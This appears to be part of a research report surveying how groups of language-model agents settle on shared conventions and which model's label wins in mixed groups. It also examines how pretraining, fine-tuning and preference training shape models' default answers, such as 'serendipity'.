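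Groups may also become too large to agree. ScienceAlert reports on experiments by De Marzo and colleagues in which the limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. Agents in those experiments could see the state of the whole group. In simulations by Flint and colleagues, GPT-4o agents knew only their own recent meetings and agreed at every group size, so the limit of 80 does not apply to the naming game.

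### Testing for a group's convention

A model's first answer can be a poor guide to what a group of its copies will do. A single trial with a small group is not much better, since ten GPT-4o agents settle on "White" in 28% of games, while a group of 1,000 almost never does.

Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, recommends testing a range of group sizes (Quadir, university press release). The results for "she" and "he" suggest that testers should also use the network the agents will run on.

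The simulations used only one model's responses to 1,365 invented histories, so the press release overstates the case when it says that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal these outcomes. But a table of such responses quickly becomes too large. With ten words instead of two, each meeting has 100 possible results, and there are 10 billion histories of five meetings. Agents that talk freely have no complete list of histories, so for most practical systems the only way to find the outcome is to run the group.

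### Whether a certain result is still a convention

People usually call something a convention only if it could have been different. Latsis (2007) finds this idea in one reading of David Hume, in which a convention implies a range of possible outcomes, none of which follows from a law. A group above the size threshold seems to fail to meet this condition.

Anagnou and Salge set the condition that similar groups can settle on different norms. The original naming game met this condition only weakly, and a game in which every run ends on the same word does not meet it. They call the result "social scaffolding", meaning that agents maintain the behaviour by reacting to one another but the structure of the interaction fixes the outcome. Their main example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to react to prices first and no market settles on being slow. A new cable cut the round-trip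 time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. By contrast, a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages found that almost everyone in a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between otherwise similar villages.

For Anagnou and Salge, it doesn't matter whether the losing word would also be stable, as long as groups never reach it from the usual start. But this report's working definition of a convention concerns how members' expectations of one another keep the group on a word, rather than how the group got there. Starting a group on the losing word and seeing whether it stays would test whether that word is also stable.

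Passaro and colleagues did this with 10,000 agents while measuring how large a committed minority must be to change a convention. The table gives the median across word pairs when all agents can meet:

| Model | Minority needed to displace the winning word | Minority needed to displace the losing word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama | 23.7% | 0.2% |

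For the first three models, the losing word usually persists unless a sizeable minority opposes it. These agents would follow their partners to either word, so their agreement looks like a convention even if the winning word was certain in advance. Llama's agreement looks much less like a convention, because its groups abandoned "short", and on some networks "her", without any committed agents. The preprint's analysis classes both words as stable, but it assumes that an agent that remembers only "her" will always say "her", so an occasional "his" may explain the difference.

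A third option is to treat conventionality as a matter of degree. *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) proposes using information theory to measure how far a solution could have been different. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, might serve this purpose here. It is 1 bit if two words are equally likely to win and 0 if one is certain to win. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", entropy falls from 0.97 bits with three agents to 0.86 with ten, 0.14 with 100 and practically zero with 1,000.

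Nothing in the game favours "her" over "his", and which word wins depends on the model. A large group of Qwen agents is certain to settle on "her", whereas a large group of GPT-4o agents would settle on "his".

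## Mixed groups and whose convention wins

Flint and colleagues did not test groups that mix models favouring different words. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed models of different strengths and gave them meaningless labels so that neither side's label had an inherent advantage.

### Three models, three meaningless labels

Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent's memory held 20 labels. Before the game, the researchers filled the Opus agents' memories with the label "fmhja", the Sonnet agents' with "hdsad" and the Haiku agents' with "vokhg". At each step, a program picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker consulted its memory and named one of the three labels, and the listener added that label to its memory and dropped the oldest one.

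Unlike the earlier naming games, this one awarded no points, and players weren't asked to agree. The prompt described only two players repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing. The design comes from Tanaka's *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which used groups of a single model. When Minegishi and colleagues repeated the single-model version with 24 copies of Haiku 4.5 and empty memories, each of the three labels won some of the games, apparently by chance.

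The outcome was much less random in mixed groups. Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven families (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5), varying which model started with which label. In every family, the strongest of the three models had its label win most often, and the weakest least often. Three evenly matched models would each win a third of the trials. Gemma 4 31B, the largest Gemma model, won 78%, while the smallest models in the three open-weight families won 7% to 9%.

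In the games the researchers plotted, all 24 agents first drifted towards an even mix of the three labels, then the whole group moved to the strongest model's label. So the strongest model's agents did not win by refusing to change, as a committed minority does.

Contests between two models had the same result. Here, 12 agents of each model played, each with a memory of six labels:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model |
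|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 of 48 (67%) |

Two evenly matched models would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 wins out of 48 only about 3% of the time.

A longer memory usually helped the larger model. Qwen 2.5 32B beat its 14B counterpart in 56% of trials when agents remembered six labels and in 92% when they remembered 40. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5 mini did not grow in this way.

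### Exaggerating the majority

Minegishi and colleagues explain these results by a model's assertion strength, which measures how far it exaggerates the majority in its own memory. Suppose an agent remembers hearing A 12 times and B eight times. If it simply reflects its memory, it says A 60% of the time, and its assertion strength w is 0. With a higher w, it says A more often. If label k fills a share m_k of the memory, the probability that the agent says k is

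m_k [1 + w(m_k − Σ m_l²)],

where the sum runs over all the labels. In this example the sum is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the agent says A with probability 0.6 × (1 + 0.08w). Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest Gemma model, has a w of 2.52 and says A 72% of the time. Gemma 4 31B has a w of 3.44 and says it 77% of the time.

That small difference adds up over hundreds of interactions. As long as an agent's own label fills most of its memory, an agent with high assertion strength repeats that label more consistently, so its partners hear the label more often. Agents with low assertion strength start passing on other labels sooner.

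The researchers estimated w from what the agents said during the games, and allowed separately for any habit of repeating the last label heard. In all three open-weight families, it rises with model size:

| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models have higher assertion strengths because they are better at in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the prompt. When the prompt lists remembered labels, the most common label is the natural continuation. But a stronger model might also recognize the set-up as a coordination game and choose the majority label in order to coordinate. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations because either would produce a high w.

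### One step of the contest

To describe the whole group, the researchers use the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²).

Here x_k is label k's share of what the group says, w_k is the assertion strength of the model that started with label k, and τ is time in memory lifetimes. One lifetime is about 20 rounds, or 480 interactions, which is roughly the time it takes to replace everything an agent remembers. A label spreads if its weighted share, w_k x_k, is above the group's average and shrinks if it is below.

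For Gemma 4, each label starts with a share of one third. The average is then (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9 = 1.017, and the first step looks like this:

| Model | Weighted share | Difference from average | Change in share per memory lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 3.44/3 = 1.147 | +0.130 | +0.043 |
| 26B | 3.19/3 = 1.063 | +0.047 | +0.016 |
| E4B | 2.52/3 = 0.840 | −0.177 | −0.059 |

The last column is each label's difference from the average multiplied by its share of one third. If these initial rates held for a full lifetime, the shares would become 37.7%, 34.9% and 27.4%. With those shares, the equation gives new rates of +0.086, +0.016 and −0.103. The largest model's label now gains twice as fast as before because it has both the highest assertion strength and the largest share.

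### Why the strongest model sometimes loses

From an equal start, the equation always leads to the strongest model's label. Real games also depend on which agents happen to speak and what they say. Together, 24 agents remember 480 labels, 160 of each kind at the start. If chance replaces seven of the largest Gemma model's labels with the middle model's, the middle model's label has the higher weighted share and begins to spread faster. A single round replaces 24 labels, so this can easily happen early in a game. The smallest model's label would need a shift of about 25 labels, which helps explain why it seldom wins.

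Chance should matter less in larger groups, as it does in groups of a single model. But the largest mixed group had only 24 agents, and Minegishi and colleagues found little change in the winning rate between groups of three and groups of 24. Memory length had a clearer effect. In groups of 24, the largest Gemma model won 42% of trials when agents remembered six labels, 83% when they remembered 20 and 78% when they remembered 40.

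The equation also has a more basic weakness in assuming that each label always spreads with the assertion strength of the model that introduced it. Once an agent of the largest model has mostly heard the smallest model's label, it exaggerates that majority too, so a weak model's label that gets ahead by luck can gain the support of the strong model's agents.

The equation described games less well when the smallest models won. According to the equation, a quantity the researchers call energy, −½ Σ w_k x_k², should never rise. It fell in 88% to 91% of rounds when the largest model won, but in only 42% to 72% when the smallest model won. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version of the equation in which each agent's assertion strength applies to whatever it is currently saying. That version described the smallest models' victories better but no longer predicted which label would win.

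The evidence that assertion strength causes a model to win is therefore limited. Within each family, models with a higher w won more often, but the researchers calculated w from the same games it is supposed to explain. A stronger test would measure each model alone and then predict the winner of a mixed game. The researchers had already asked 18 models, one at a time, to respond to 66 invented memories, but they used the answers only to check that a model says a label more often when its memory contains more of that label. Response tables like those of Flint and colleagues could also predict the winner, with a separate table for each model in the simulated group.

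### Models from different labs

Minegishi and colleagues ran one test across model families, using three open-weight models of similar size. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials. If there were 108 trials, as in the main experiment, three evenly matched models would split the wins at least this unevenly about one time in six. The researchers conclude that no model clearly dominates when sizes are similar.

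The test suggests that general ability is not what gives a model influence. On MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2%, the small Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4% and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0%. Yet Qwen 2.5 32B nearly tied with Gemma 4 31B and usually beat E4B, so size predicts these results better than MMLU-Pro scores do.

But size may not be a good predictor of whose convention wins across labs either. The smallest Gemma model has a higher assertion strength than the middle models of both Qwen families. If the estimates carry over to mixed families, its convention should win against theirs, even though it is smaller. Nobody has reported testing this.

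This leaves the question of frontier models from rival labs almost entirely unanswered. The test covered only two developers, and two of its three models came from the same one. Claude, GPT and Gemini never played against each other. Assertion strength could not predict the result either, because the researchers' estimates did not distinguish between the large and middle models in families available only through a developer's online service (API).

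*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from pairs of models that debated controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model tended to end up with a characteristic style and content, and a model paired with a different one moved partway towards its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Haiku was the weakest of the three Claude models in the naming game, so a model that usually loses to the larger Claude models may still influence models from other labs. But Ko and Geiping mainly measured how the models wrote, and influence over style may not carry over to a choice of label.

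Influence is also unequal in larger mixed groups. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that mixed groups reached consensus more slowly than single-model groups, and that models with moderate views, such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, mediated between those with more extreme views.

Unlike Minegishi and colleagues' agents, agents from different companies may also know who they are dealing with. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. Models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, but 6.9% when the prompt labeled the peers as GPT models and the tested model as part of another family. The rate was 16.4% when the peers supposedly came from the model's own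 family, which was not a statistically significant increase over the rate with no label.

Even an arbitrary division had an effect. When the prompt assigned a model to Group Blue and its peers to Group Green, the model adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the time. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these differences. If names or labels reveal which company an agent comes from, agents that answer without reasoning might resist a rival's convention. But this may not follow, because Soffer and colleagues tested resistance to wrong answers, and an arbitrary convention can't be wrong.

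### Labels that carry meaning

Using random strings keeps the models' default preferences from affecting which convention wins. With ordinary words, two models might already prefer the same one, as they did for many categories in Parikh's census, and then neither has to switch. If they prefer different words, the result depends on how strong those preferences are and how closely each model follows its memory.

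Researchers have tested meaningful labels mostly in groups whose agents all run the same model. For example, Tanaka found that groups of eight GPT-4o agents could settle on either "Dog" or "Cat", while groups of 800 always chose "Cat".

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) comes closest to testing whose convention wins in mixed groups. Groups of three agents chose between two options, with an adjustable push towards one of them. The agents saw each other's answers and could change their own. On a scale from −1 (everyone chooses one option) to +1 (everyone chooses the other), groups of identical agents finished between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and the push. Groups with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek finished between −0.5 and 0.2.

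Mixing the models therefore weakened the biased consensus. Minegishi and colleagues warn, however, that a mixed group may adopt its strongest member's view. These results are compatible because Okawa measured how far small groups leaned after a limited number of rounds, while Minegishi and colleagues let larger groups play until they agreed. Okawa did not examine whose preference prevailed, but an equation fitted only to the groups of identical agents closely predicted how the mixed groups behaved. Minegishi and colleagues' account still lacks this kind of advance prediction.

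In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model different expertise and let them exchange messages about mathematics problems. Agents that currently held the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. On political statements, which have no agreed answer, the groups often drifted rightward.

*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that in groups of different models, smaller models usually deferred to larger ones, but larger ones deferred more often when the experimenters rotated the answers. System prompts could also change which models deferred. A strong model's advantage in the naming game may therefore shrink when agents have reasons to prefer one answer, but Minegishi and colleagues have not tested their mixed groups on questions with a correct answer.

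### Unequal numbers and unequal memories

Companies often run one strong model alongside many cheaper ones, but Minegishi and colleagues always used equal numbers of each. Under their equation for two models, the stronger one's label should spread if its starting share is above w_weak/(w_strong + w_weak). For the largest and smallest Gemma models, this threshold is 2.52/5.96, or 42%, so 11 agents of the larger model should usually prevail over 13 of the smaller one.

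For Qwen 3.5, the same calculation gives only 7%, which implies that two agents of the 122B model could lead 22 agents of the 9B model. This is hard to believe because about 96% of what those two agents hear would come from the smaller model. Their memories would soon fill with its label, and they would begin to exaggerate that majority. The equation ignores this effect, so the number of agents running each model probably matters more than the equation implies.

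Experiments with unequal groups have so far mostly used copies of one model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) tested groups of agents split 70/30 or 90/10 between opposing opinions. The outcome depended strongly on the model. In at least one 70/30 case with maximum contact between the two sides, the minority's side of the question became the more common one.

Nobody has reported a mixed game in which one side remembers earlier rounds and the other doesn't. Minegishi et al. and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert both varied the length of memory, but only for all agents at once. Games with unequal memory could easily arise in practice, for example when a long-running agent works with assistants that start every conversation from scratch. An agent without memory can't learn which label its partners use. If it has a strong default, it will keep repeating it and have the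 same effect as a committed agent. If it has none, as when the labels are random strings, it will mostly add noise.

The formula for a single agent gives a rough idea of how many agents without memory it would take to change a convention. Suppose a share p of a large group always says A by default, and the rest start with memories full of B. Once A fills a share m of those memories, it continues to spread as long as

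p > (1 − p) w m(1 − 2m).

The right-hand side is greatest when m is one quarter, so A takes over if p/(1 − p) is greater than w/8. This requires about 30% of the group to lack memory if the agents with memory have the assertion strength of the largest Gemma model, and about 24% if they have that of the smallest. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that a weak model's default could win out over a stronger model's simply because the stronger model can learn.

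## How training sets the defaults, and who thereby chooses them

Where defaults come from matters if they can outweigh a partner's ability to learn. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini release only finished models, but a few open projects also publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Parikh ran the census's 96 prompts 20 times each on checkpoints from four of these projects.

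The first checkpoint is the base model, which has had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example replies. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. These projects mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model receives rewards for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

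The table covers the three projects with checkpoints for every stage. It shows each checkpoint's surprisal against the 105 models in the census and, in brackets, how often the checkpoint gave those models' most common answer.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 bits (23%) | 5.82 bits (25%) | 8.69 bits (5%) |
| After SFT | 2.44 bits (54%) | 3.74 bits (37%) | 5.62 bits (22%) |
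| After DPO | 2.18 bits (58%) | 3.36 bits (43%) | 5.75 bits (19%) |
| After RL | 2.15 bits (57%) | 3.26 bits (42%) | 5.92 bits (18%) |

SFT makes by far the largest difference in all three. In the largest model, it raises the chance that two copies both give the usual answer from at least 5% to at least 29%. The later stages change little, and in Tülu they move the answers slightly away from the usual ones.

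Part of the first step is learning to answer, since a base model only continues a text and may not name a tree. Parikh therefore also took the census's top answers in each category, about six on average, and checked which had the highest probability in a base model. The census winner did in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the winner's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

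In most categories, the common answer was ahead of its main rivals before assistant training. The test compares only answers popular among finished models, so a base model might rank some other tree above all of them.

### Where "serendipity" comes from

"Serendipity", the most common answer to "Pick a word", doesn't fit this pattern. Parikh prompted OLMo 3.1 32B about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never produced "serendipity". It was the top answer after SFT, at 14%, but fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu never produced it in 50 tries at any stage.

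OLMo's fine-tuning data contain the word "serendipity" in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples show an assistant using software tools, including an invented tool that returns a random word. That tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. Another model wrote this material, so OLMo may have picked up that model's tendency to choose the word.

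That is only a correlation. As future work, Parikh proposes testing for a causal link by training the same base model with and without those examples. The explanation is also incomplete, because OLMo had almost stopped giving the word by the end of its training, while the models in the census gave it 46% of the time.

### Common words and winning words

Models do not seem to simply repeat whatever word they have read most often. Parikh compared their answers with word frequencies from several large collections of text. In only 14 of 96 categories, the winning answer was also the most common in those texts among all the answers models gave. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

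Frequency has some influence, since more frequent words within a category tended to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But a program choosing among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) likewise report, from a preliminary analysis in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, that frequency in the pretraining text does not predict which answers win. A frequent word may not be the one people write when they want an example of a vegetable, but neither study tested whether use as an example explains which answers win.

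### What example replies can change

Fortier and colleagues tested how much SFT can alter a default by writing some of the training data themselves. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they planned to ask about. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite metaphor for every topic except hope, so it had not copied these favourites from the examples.

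The researchers then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. An example using its sixth most common comparison had much less effect, and that comparison made up only 1% to 12% of answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river.

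Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a default but not introduce one. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the implausible comparison for time after five to seven copies of the example, which is under 1% of this small training set. Nobody has reported how many copies it would take among the millions of examples that commercial developers use.

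Even before post-training, base models from different labs agree on some defaults and differ on others. Fortier and colleagues got three of them to behave like assistants by starting the text with "Sure! Happy to help." All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. OLMo and Qwen would therefore choose the same metaphor for time in at least 65% of pairings, and Llama and OLMo in less than a quarter.

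The default also depended on how the researchers asked. Without the friendly opening, the base models' comparisons for time were much more varied and included a rubber band and a worm. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found the same with random numbers. They gave models 15 tasks, such as choosing a digit, and began the reply in 100 ways, from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations". A base model favoured 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the answers resembled those the base model had given after one of the openings. DPO and RL then mostly concentrated the answers on the same few numbers.

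On this account, a base model contains many possible defaults and SFT selects one. The resemblance is partly a product of the method, since Samanta and colleagues searched the 100 openings for the closest match after seeing the result. But an opening chosen from OLMo 2's base model also predicted where answers would concentrate in Tülu, which has a different base, Llama 3.1. Separate projects may therefore select similar defaults without copying each other.

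### Two DeepSeek models from one base

Later training on the same base model can also make a large difference. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from the base model V3. According to DeepSeek's documentation, v3-0324 came from a new round of post-training, while v3.2 went through continued training and a new form of RL. In the census, their most common answers differ in 40 of 96 categories, and surprisal is 3.23 bits for v3.2, compared with 1.61 for v3-0324.

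Most of this gap arises because v3.2 varies its answers more than v3-0324. Parikh found that v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in only seven. At temperature 0, the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. When the eight answers are scattered, which one is most common depends partly on luck, so 40 probably overstates the number of defaults that really changed. The comparison still shows that models with the same base can give different answers. But "continued training" covers more than post-training, so the difference may not come from SFT or RL alone.

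### The case for preference training

Other researchers attribute the narrowing to preference training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each factual question ten times and counted the questions for which all ten answers were essentially the same. For a model built on Mistral 7B, these made up 0.0% of questions at the base stage, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, they made up only 0.5% after DPO and RL. Liu also reports that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that a measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO.

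Liu measured how often a model repeats its own answer, while the census measures how often it gives the same answer as other models. Both accounts could be right if SFT selects the common answer and DPO makes the model repeat it more consistently.

The training data also affects which stage narrows the answers most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same three stages with different data. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at SFT and 4% at DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. They finished with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Models that went straight from the base to RL kept 93%, so RL alone does not make answers uniform.

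Preference training can strengthen a default even if it reflects people's preferences perfectly. In one common form, a reward model, trained on people's comparisons, scores each reply. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the probability of answer y after such training:

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) × e^(β r(y)),

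where r(y) is the score and β sets how strongly it counts. Suppose a model says "apple" 70% of the time and "orange" 30%, and people also prefer apple in 70% of comparisons. The odds for apple before training are 7 to 3. A reward model that captures people's preference exactly multiplies them by another 7/3 when β is 1, so the trained model says "apple" 84% of the time. Two copies now match 74% of the time instead of 58%. With β at 5, the model says "apple" more than 99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. If people were indifferent between the two fruits, the scores would be equal and the default would stay at 70%.

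People may prefer one answer to another even when both are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the people who compare replies systematically favour familiar text. Reward models seem to have a similar preference. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten gave higher scores to more frequent words. All ten did so when the question used "best" instead of "greatest", and seven did when it used "worst".

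Positive words are also more frequent in English, which could explain part of the result. After accounting for frequency, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Parikh also cites Jiang and colleagues as showing that reward models prefer the most common outputs, but their experiment found that reward models agree less with people's ratings when people consider the replies about equally good. That doesn't necessarily mean the models favour the common reply.

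The census's winners are seldom the most frequent words, so a preference for frequent words can't explain them. A preference for familiar answers, in people and reward models, could explain them only if an answer's familiarity differs from how often the word occurs.

Training can narrow a model's output even without preference data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models learned an artificial language from samples. Most produced less varied text than the language itself, although those trained on the least data could produce more varied text.

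Nearly all this evidence comes from models made by one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which produced both OLMo and Tülu. Its checkpoints supply every complete sequence of training stages in the census, and Fortier, Samanta, Karouzos and their colleagues also used its checkpoints. Other labs may use quite different data and methods.

### Training on other models' words

Defaults might also spread from lab to lab through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues report that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other version started from the reasoning version's supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and added examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DeepSeek also trained v3-0324 on outputs from its own R1.

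Whether particular defaults pass between models this way is still conjecture. The reasoning version's 62% loss of diversity is consistent with the idea, since all its examples came from two models, but it doesn't show that the version adopted QwQ's or R1's most common answers. The experiment with metaphors suggests that copied text mainly reinforces answers a base model already tends to give. DeepSeek v3.2 also has model-written reasoning in its ancestry, yet it is one of the least conformist models in the census, so such ancestry does not always make a model conformist.

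Similar phrasing across labs is ambiguous too. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but say the cause is unclear because labs keep their training details private. The same advertisements may also have been in both models' training data.

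Models could also pick up defaults during pretraining, from web pages written by chatbots. Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest it may have been trained on more assistant-style text.

An unusual default would be easier to trace to its source than oak or rose. For example, Google's Gemma tends to name characters in its stories Elara, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). A developer could train two copies of a base model on Gemma's stories, with the name removed from the stories given to one copy. Comparing how often each copy then used "Elara" would show whether the default had come from Gemma.

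### Who chooses

**The writers of the source text** supply most of the candidates and, through the base model, a rough ranking of them. No single writer controls the result, and no experiment has yet connected a default to particular documents. The lab that collects the text has more control, and its choices can affect developers who build on its model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. When scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to "Love", and the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom". In the researchers' own experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of this kind of difference between Gemma and Llama, and that many were not enough for Qwen.

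Whoever writes the example replies used in training can make a model's leading answer nearly certain with a single example, at least in a small model with a small training set. They can also introduce a new default by repeating it often enough. Many of these writers are now models, so a person may have chosen the teacher model and the prompts without choosing any of the answers.

**Post-training teams** choose the examples and rewards that determine how strongly a model sticks to its defaults. The best evidence for this comes from the two DeepSeek models and the two versions of OLMo 3. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding just 0.7% of data that favoured lists raised the rate at which a reward model preferred replies with lists from 51% to 77.5%. A team could shift many defaults through small choices like this without meaning to.

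Labs whose outputs other developers train on may influence defaults well beyond their own products. These labs have clearly supplied training text, but nobody has measured how many defaults other models learned from it. The labs also don't control which of their outputs a developer selects.

The companies that host models control settings that many users never see. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning can be turned off. They averaged 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning, so their answers without reasoning were typically about a third less likely among the other models. Turning reasoning off moved 22 of the 25 away from the common answers.

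This seems to conflict with other results. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to think thoroughly before picking, the models' answers became more varied, and Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing OLMo 3's reasoning left the diversity of its final answers almost unchanged. But the experiments differ, because Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning in a model trained to always use it, and measured how much that model's own answers varied, not how closely they matched other models' answers. Reasoning could change which answers a model gives without changing how much they vary.

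Temperature gives hosts limited control. Every Claude model in the census, and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, ignored the request for temperature 0. Raising the temperature may not make choices much more varied either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which a model should choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the favourite's score exceeded its rival's by over 14. A gap of 14 makes the favourite about 1.2 million times as likely as its rival at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

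**Developers who write prompts** have the most immediate control. In the census, diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone". When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond, so two models would match at least 77% of the time. Labels can matter as much as wording. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred option C whatever it stood for. Developers also decide the order of a list, and that order can determine the answer, as it did for several models in the naming game.

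Developers can also use the prompt to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity of models' replies. But two developers who word the same task differently can unknowingly lead their agents to different answers, even if both use the same model.

It is unclear whether any lab measures these defaults or sets them on purpose. Parikh writes that none of the measures that labs optimize for seems to track how conformist a model's answers are. This is an outsider's inference from the models' behaviour, and labs may well run unpublished tests. Such a test would take little work, since the census needs only 768 one-word answers from each model.

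## Whether the defaults should be designed

Nobody seems to have decided that language models should say "serendipity" or that a light should mean "cat". Developers could keep leaving such defaults to training, or they could agree on particular answers. They could also agree on a rule for when an agent shouldn't rely on a default, have agents communicate instead of guessing, or give them different roles. Developers can combine these approaches, since an everyday choice may need a different solution from one that nobody foresaw.

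### Leaving defaults to training

Defaults that come from human writing take no extra work, need no central authority and often work. Two models in Parikh's census match at least 40% of the time on average without any attempt to coordinate. Alphabetical order let programs from different labs work together almost perfectly in the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, a game that a committee designing defaults would be very unlikely to cover.

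Defaults can change from one release to the next without warning, and a lab may have little reason to fix a mismatch between its defaults and those of its rivals. For example, GPT-5.2's programs for Cat and Dog worked well with each other but badly with programs from other labs' models. Customers who notice the mismatch might buy all their agents from one company, which would benefit that company.

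Publishing defaults would solve part of the problem without anyone having to design them. A lab could run the census before each release and publish the answers that had changed, so that people who build other agents could adjust. This would work for names and formats, but less well for codes that a model makes up during a task.

### Agreeing on particular answers

If all developers agreed that "on" means cat, every pair in Cat and Dog could score 10, twice what the safe choice earns. People already settle many choices this way. The date 03/04 can mean 3 April or 4 March, and a standard that puts the year first, then the month, removes the doubt for everyone who follows it.

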